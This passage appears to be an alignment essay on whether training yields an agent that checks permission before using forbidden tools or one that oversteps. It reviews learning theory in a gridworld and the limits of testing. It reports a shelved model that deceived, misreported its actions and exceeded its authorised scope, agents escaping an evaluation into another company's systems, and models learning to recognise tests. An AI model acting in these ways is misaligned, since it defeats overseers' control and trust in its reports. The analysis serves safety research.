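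Adding a few such tasks to training may not help much. A run of DeepSeek's size, with 512 questions in each of 650 rounds, would contain about 33 such tasks if one task in 10,000 offered a forbidden tool and penalised its use. If the policy used the tool 99% of the time, all 16 answers would use it in about 85% of these tasks, and those tasks would produce no update. Only about 5 of the 33 would teach the policy anything.

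In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied a similar ambiguity in trained networks. A network steers a mouse across an 11-by-11 grid to a piece of cheese. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. They cite earlier work in which a network trained this way went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

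In their own runs, the cheese lay in a random place in some of the attempts. When it did so in 60% of them, training typically went through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later did it go straight to the cheese wherever it was. The first two stages lasted a long time and ended abruptly, so a developer who stopped training during the second would have released a mouse that headed for the corner rather than the cheese.

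### Whether theory can say which policy training picks

Something in training has to determine whether the learner ends up with P or Q. A method's inductive bias is its tendency to pick one of many models that fit the data equally well. Researchers disagree about whether a theory of inductive bias can help with real systems.

Elliott and colleagues extend singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its parameter space. In place of gradient training, they analyse an ideal learner that assigns a probability to every parameter setting. After n attempts, it weights each setting by exp(−n · shortfall), where the shortfall is the measured gap to the best achievable reward. (The paper calls this gap regret.) For a region of similar settings, what matters is approximately

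n · shortfall + c · ln n

and the region with the lowest value gets most of the probability. The number c, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. It is low if many nearby settings do almost equally well.

Across 25 networks, the average estimate of c was 28 in the first stage, 126 for corner-seeking and 329 for cheese-seeking. At each transition, the shortfall fell sharply and the estimate of c rose, as the theory predicts. For example, given the difference of about 200 between corner-seeking and cheese-seeking, the formula would favour corner-seeking for the first 250,000 attempts if it lost 0.01 of reward per attempt, and for about the first 3 million if it lost 0.001. If corner-seeking lost nothing, the formula would favour it however long training continued.

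The theory therefore predicts that training will favour the simpler of P and Q, and that more data of the same kind will strengthen this effect. The simpler policy is probably Q, because P has the extra step of checking for permission. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues more generally that many sets of training data may lead to simplistic and dangerous alternatives to the intended behaviour. Since most alignment methods work by shaping the data, a theory of this bias towards simplicity could help developers choose which examples to add.

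This ideal learner is still far from a real training run, and Elliott and colleagues say that its exact relation to gradient training is an open question. Their theorem allows data from changing policies but treats the attempts as independent, whereas in on-policy training earlier samples determine later policies. It also assumes that no attempt can beat the best expected reward from its starting state, which holds in a deterministic grid but not in a task where luck affects the reward.

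Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for optimism in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss during training and repeat experiments easily. Theory has already given engineers a rule for tuning the learning rate on a small network and carrying it over to a large one. Simon and colleagues expect theory to answer, among other questions, whether networks minimise some measure of complexity among the functions that fit the data. An answer would bear directly on P and Q.

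The most serious objection for on-policy training is path dependence, which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, ranking finished policies by complexity is not enough to predict which one training will produce, because the order in which a model learns things also matters. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* analyses the high and low cases separately, on the grounds that researchers understand inductive biases too poorly to choose between them. On-policy training is a reason to expect high path dependence, since a model's early habits affect the data it later trains on.

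Training runs can take different paths to the same endpoint. In one setting of the gridworld, some runs skipped the corner-seeking stage and others went through it, and both kinds went on to seek the cheese. However, the data in that setting favoured one endpoint, whereas no training data favour P over Q. A better reply is that theory can predict odds instead of a single outcome, as it did for natural policy gradient in the three-answer problem. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that networks trained from different random seeds develop similar internal representations, though they note that the result depends on how one measures similarity. Even if the networks represented "permitted" identically, that would not show whether a policy uses the representation.

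A language model goes through training on text, fine-tuning on examples and often several kinds of reinforcement learning, and developers change the recipe between models. Small details can matter, as the cap on probability ratios did in the coin-toss runs, so a theory of one algorithm with one fixed reward may not describe any model that a company releases. Simon and colleagues do not answer this objection, but they do discuss whether language models are too complicated for theory, and reply that theories of single components are useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. That is convincing for learning rates, where a mistake wastes computing time, but less so for P and Q, because a later stage of training can replace the policy an earlier stage produced.

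Theory may also come too late for the agents that companies are releasing now. Simon and colleagues expect theory to answer their open questions within the next decade, and they say that building up to language models will take considerable time. The reply is that partial theories already help, human experts working with AI may speed up progress, and people can't oversee AI systems well without a theory they can understand.

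The theory's usefulness depends largely on whether someone can calculate the complexity of a behaviour before a network has learned it. So far, Elliott and colleagues have estimated it on networks that already showed the behaviour, in a grid with 14,520 states. Even so, the theory suggests that if the intended behaviour includes a condition that never makes a difference in training, the model may well learn the behaviour without that condition.

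### Testing the finished model

Developers currently find out where training has settled by testing the trained model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In the company's own tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of its actions, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

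Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks. This resembles policy Q, which gets more done because it doesn't stop to ask, but the resemblance doesn't establish the cause, which OpenAI said it would investigate. Training may have left overstepping unconstrained, as in the example, or rewarded it directly.

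A test that includes forbidden tools can separate P from Q without any theory of training, but it can't rule out rare violations. If an agent oversteps in none of 3,000 independent test tasks, its true rate on tasks of that kind is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 1,000 violations in a million such tasks. The test also gives no guarantee about other kinds of task, and testing a capable agent can cause harm. Digital Trends describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

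According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. If the training uses the cases that the tests uncovered, those cases are no longer an independent test. Suppose the tests caught Q using a forbidden e-mail tool, and the developer trains on such cases. P earns the maximum reward, but so does a policy that asks before using e-mail and uses every other forbidden tool without asking, so repeating the e-mail tests would not distinguish them.

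Testing and retraining a model until it passes is also an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The loop keeps any model that passes, whether that model respects permissions or has only learned to recognise the tests. To tell these apart, developers need test cases that they did not use in training or in the earlier selection.
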